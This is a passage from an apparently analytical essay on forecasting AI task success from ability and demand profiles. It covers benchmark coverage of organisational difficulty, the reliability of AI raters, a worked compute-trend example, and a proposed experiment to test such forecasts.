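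Barres and colleagues list six sources of organisational difficulty: dependence on other activities, scattered information, divided authority, timing, conflicting interests and conditions that change during the work. METR's messiness factors overlap with a few of these. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, only 118 (23%) are described as including any of the six. In these benchmarks, authority usually takes the form of a written policy, and work with colleagues is almost absent.

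This is good evidence that most published trends contain little information about organisational difficulty. It doesn't show that AI systems handle this difficulty badly or improve at it slowly, because the count covers what benchmarks contain, not how models perform. Models might learn to find the right person and ask the right question as quickly as they learned to program. A demand profile for office work would need scales for these six conditions, but the 18 scales of Zhou and colleagues include none for authority or conflicting interests.

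### Who rates the demands

The ratings depend somewhat on the rater. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, scoring 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the rating with DeepSeek-V3, they predicted success on new tasks and benchmarks with almost the same accuracy. With a much smaller Llama model as the rater, accuracy on new benchmarks fell from 0.75 to 0.71.

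Ratings can become circular if an AI rater recognises the kinds of question that AI systems get wrong and rates them as more demanding. Using detailed written criteria and rating every question before any model attempts it both reduce this risk. Workplaces are harder to rate than exam questions because an AI can read an exam question in full, but a job description leaves out practical difficulties such as colleagues who don't answer emails.

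In *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, Pereyda and Holder (2021) measured complexity without raters. They trained neural networks of many sizes on five tasks and used the network size needed to reach each score as the measure of complexity. Sorting images into 100 categories ranked as the most complex task and balancing a pole as the least, which is a sensible order. But the measure is derived from how AI systems perform, so it can't provide independent evidence that complexity lowers performance.

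### Whether the scales will last

The ADeLe Team, which created the 18 scales, argues that they will outlast measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's scale can shift whenever its models and benchmarks change, whereas the written definition of a level on the 18 scales, such as level 4, stays the same whatever models come out.

Ability estimates near the top of each scale are much less reliable. The best models already succeeded on many level-5 questions, so their abilities lie beyond the highest level in the data. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model fails completely at an imaginary level 20, and gave this point as much weight as all the real results together. An ability estimate of 7 therefore depends heavily on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of criteria for levels 5 to 10, which is probably overdue, since o1 is now two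 years old.

### A compute trend for each ability

A profile describes an existing model, so forecasting a future model's success requires predicting each of its abilities from the compute trend. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning and the ability to pick out relevant information rose most in models trained to reason at length before answering. If abilities respond differently to compute, then success will rise with compute at different rates in environments that rely on different abilities.

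In a hypothetical example, a task fails if either knowledge or planning is inadequate, so the lower of the two probabilities determines the result. A tenfold increase in compute raises knowledge by 1 but planning by only 0.25.

| Training compute, relative to the first model | Knowledge minus demand | Planning minus demand | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| 10 | −1 | 0.25 | 27% |
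| 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

A straight line fitted to the first three models on the logit scale would predict 88% for the last one. That forecast would be 15 points too high, despite the line's perfect fit to the first three, because planning becomes the limiting ability after the third model. A profile with a separate trend for each ability would predict this change.

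The data for such trends are still poor. Zhou and colleagues cover just two model families and plot abilities against the number of parameters, which is only a partial substitute for training compute. In both families, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale. Each family has only four or five models, so this could be a real slowdown or something peculiar to the largest models. Forecasts might need fewer trends, since six of the ratings predicted success almost as well as all of them (0.74 instead of 0.75 on new benchmarks), though the most useful ratings differed between families.

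### A design for a transfer test

An experiment that varied compute and complexity together could show whether profiles forecast better than a single trend. It might work like this:

1. Take two model families with six sizes each, covering four orders of magnitude of known training compute. Within a family, every model has the same training data, algorithms and tuning. All get the same tools and the same inference budget, and a second round repeats everything with ten times the budget.
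2. Choose 80 unrelated office tasks and build six versions of each. The basic version supplies all the information. Four others each add one demand: more steps, facts that only colleagues know, an approval that someone else must give, or a rule that changes midway. The sixth version combines all four.
3. Before any model runs, have people who do this work rate every version on the demand scales, alongside AI raters from developers outside the test. Publish the ratings. Other workers then attempt a sample of the tasks, to confirm that they are possible.
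4. Fit the forecasts to the four smaller models in each family, using only the first five versions. Register predictions for the two larger models on the combined version, with error ranges.
5. Run the larger models and score the predictions.

The basic version of the merger task would put the handbook, the agreement and the staff records in one folder. In the combined version, the benefits administrator would have the records, the consultant would reply only after a reminder, and the legal department would change the definition of service halfway through. Barres and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how well AI models stand in for real colleagues, so real people should play these roles in some of the runs.

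The test would compare three forecasts. The first applies the curve from the basic version unchanged. The second keeps that curve's slope but lowers its level according to how much each added demand reduced the smaller models' performance. The third fits a compute trend to each ability and predicts success from the resulting ability profile. A suitable score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where lower is better, so a prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the model succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. If the third forecast scores no better than the second, forecasters don't need the 18 scales.

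The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the difference to detect. Suppose that between the smallest and largest models, success rises from 30% to 70% on the basic version but only from 30% to 50% on the combined version, which is half the increase on the logit scale. With about 80 unrelated tasks per version, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting this difference, if larger models rarely fail tasks that smaller ones complete. METR's comparison of tidy and messy tasks had about 26 tasks per group.

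The combined versions still resemble the tasks used for fitting. A stricter test would hold back a whole environment, such as a simulated hospital admissions desk, and give the forecasters only its demand ratings. The strictest test would predict the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer planning a training run with ten times the compute could register the model's expected abilities and success rates before the run begins.
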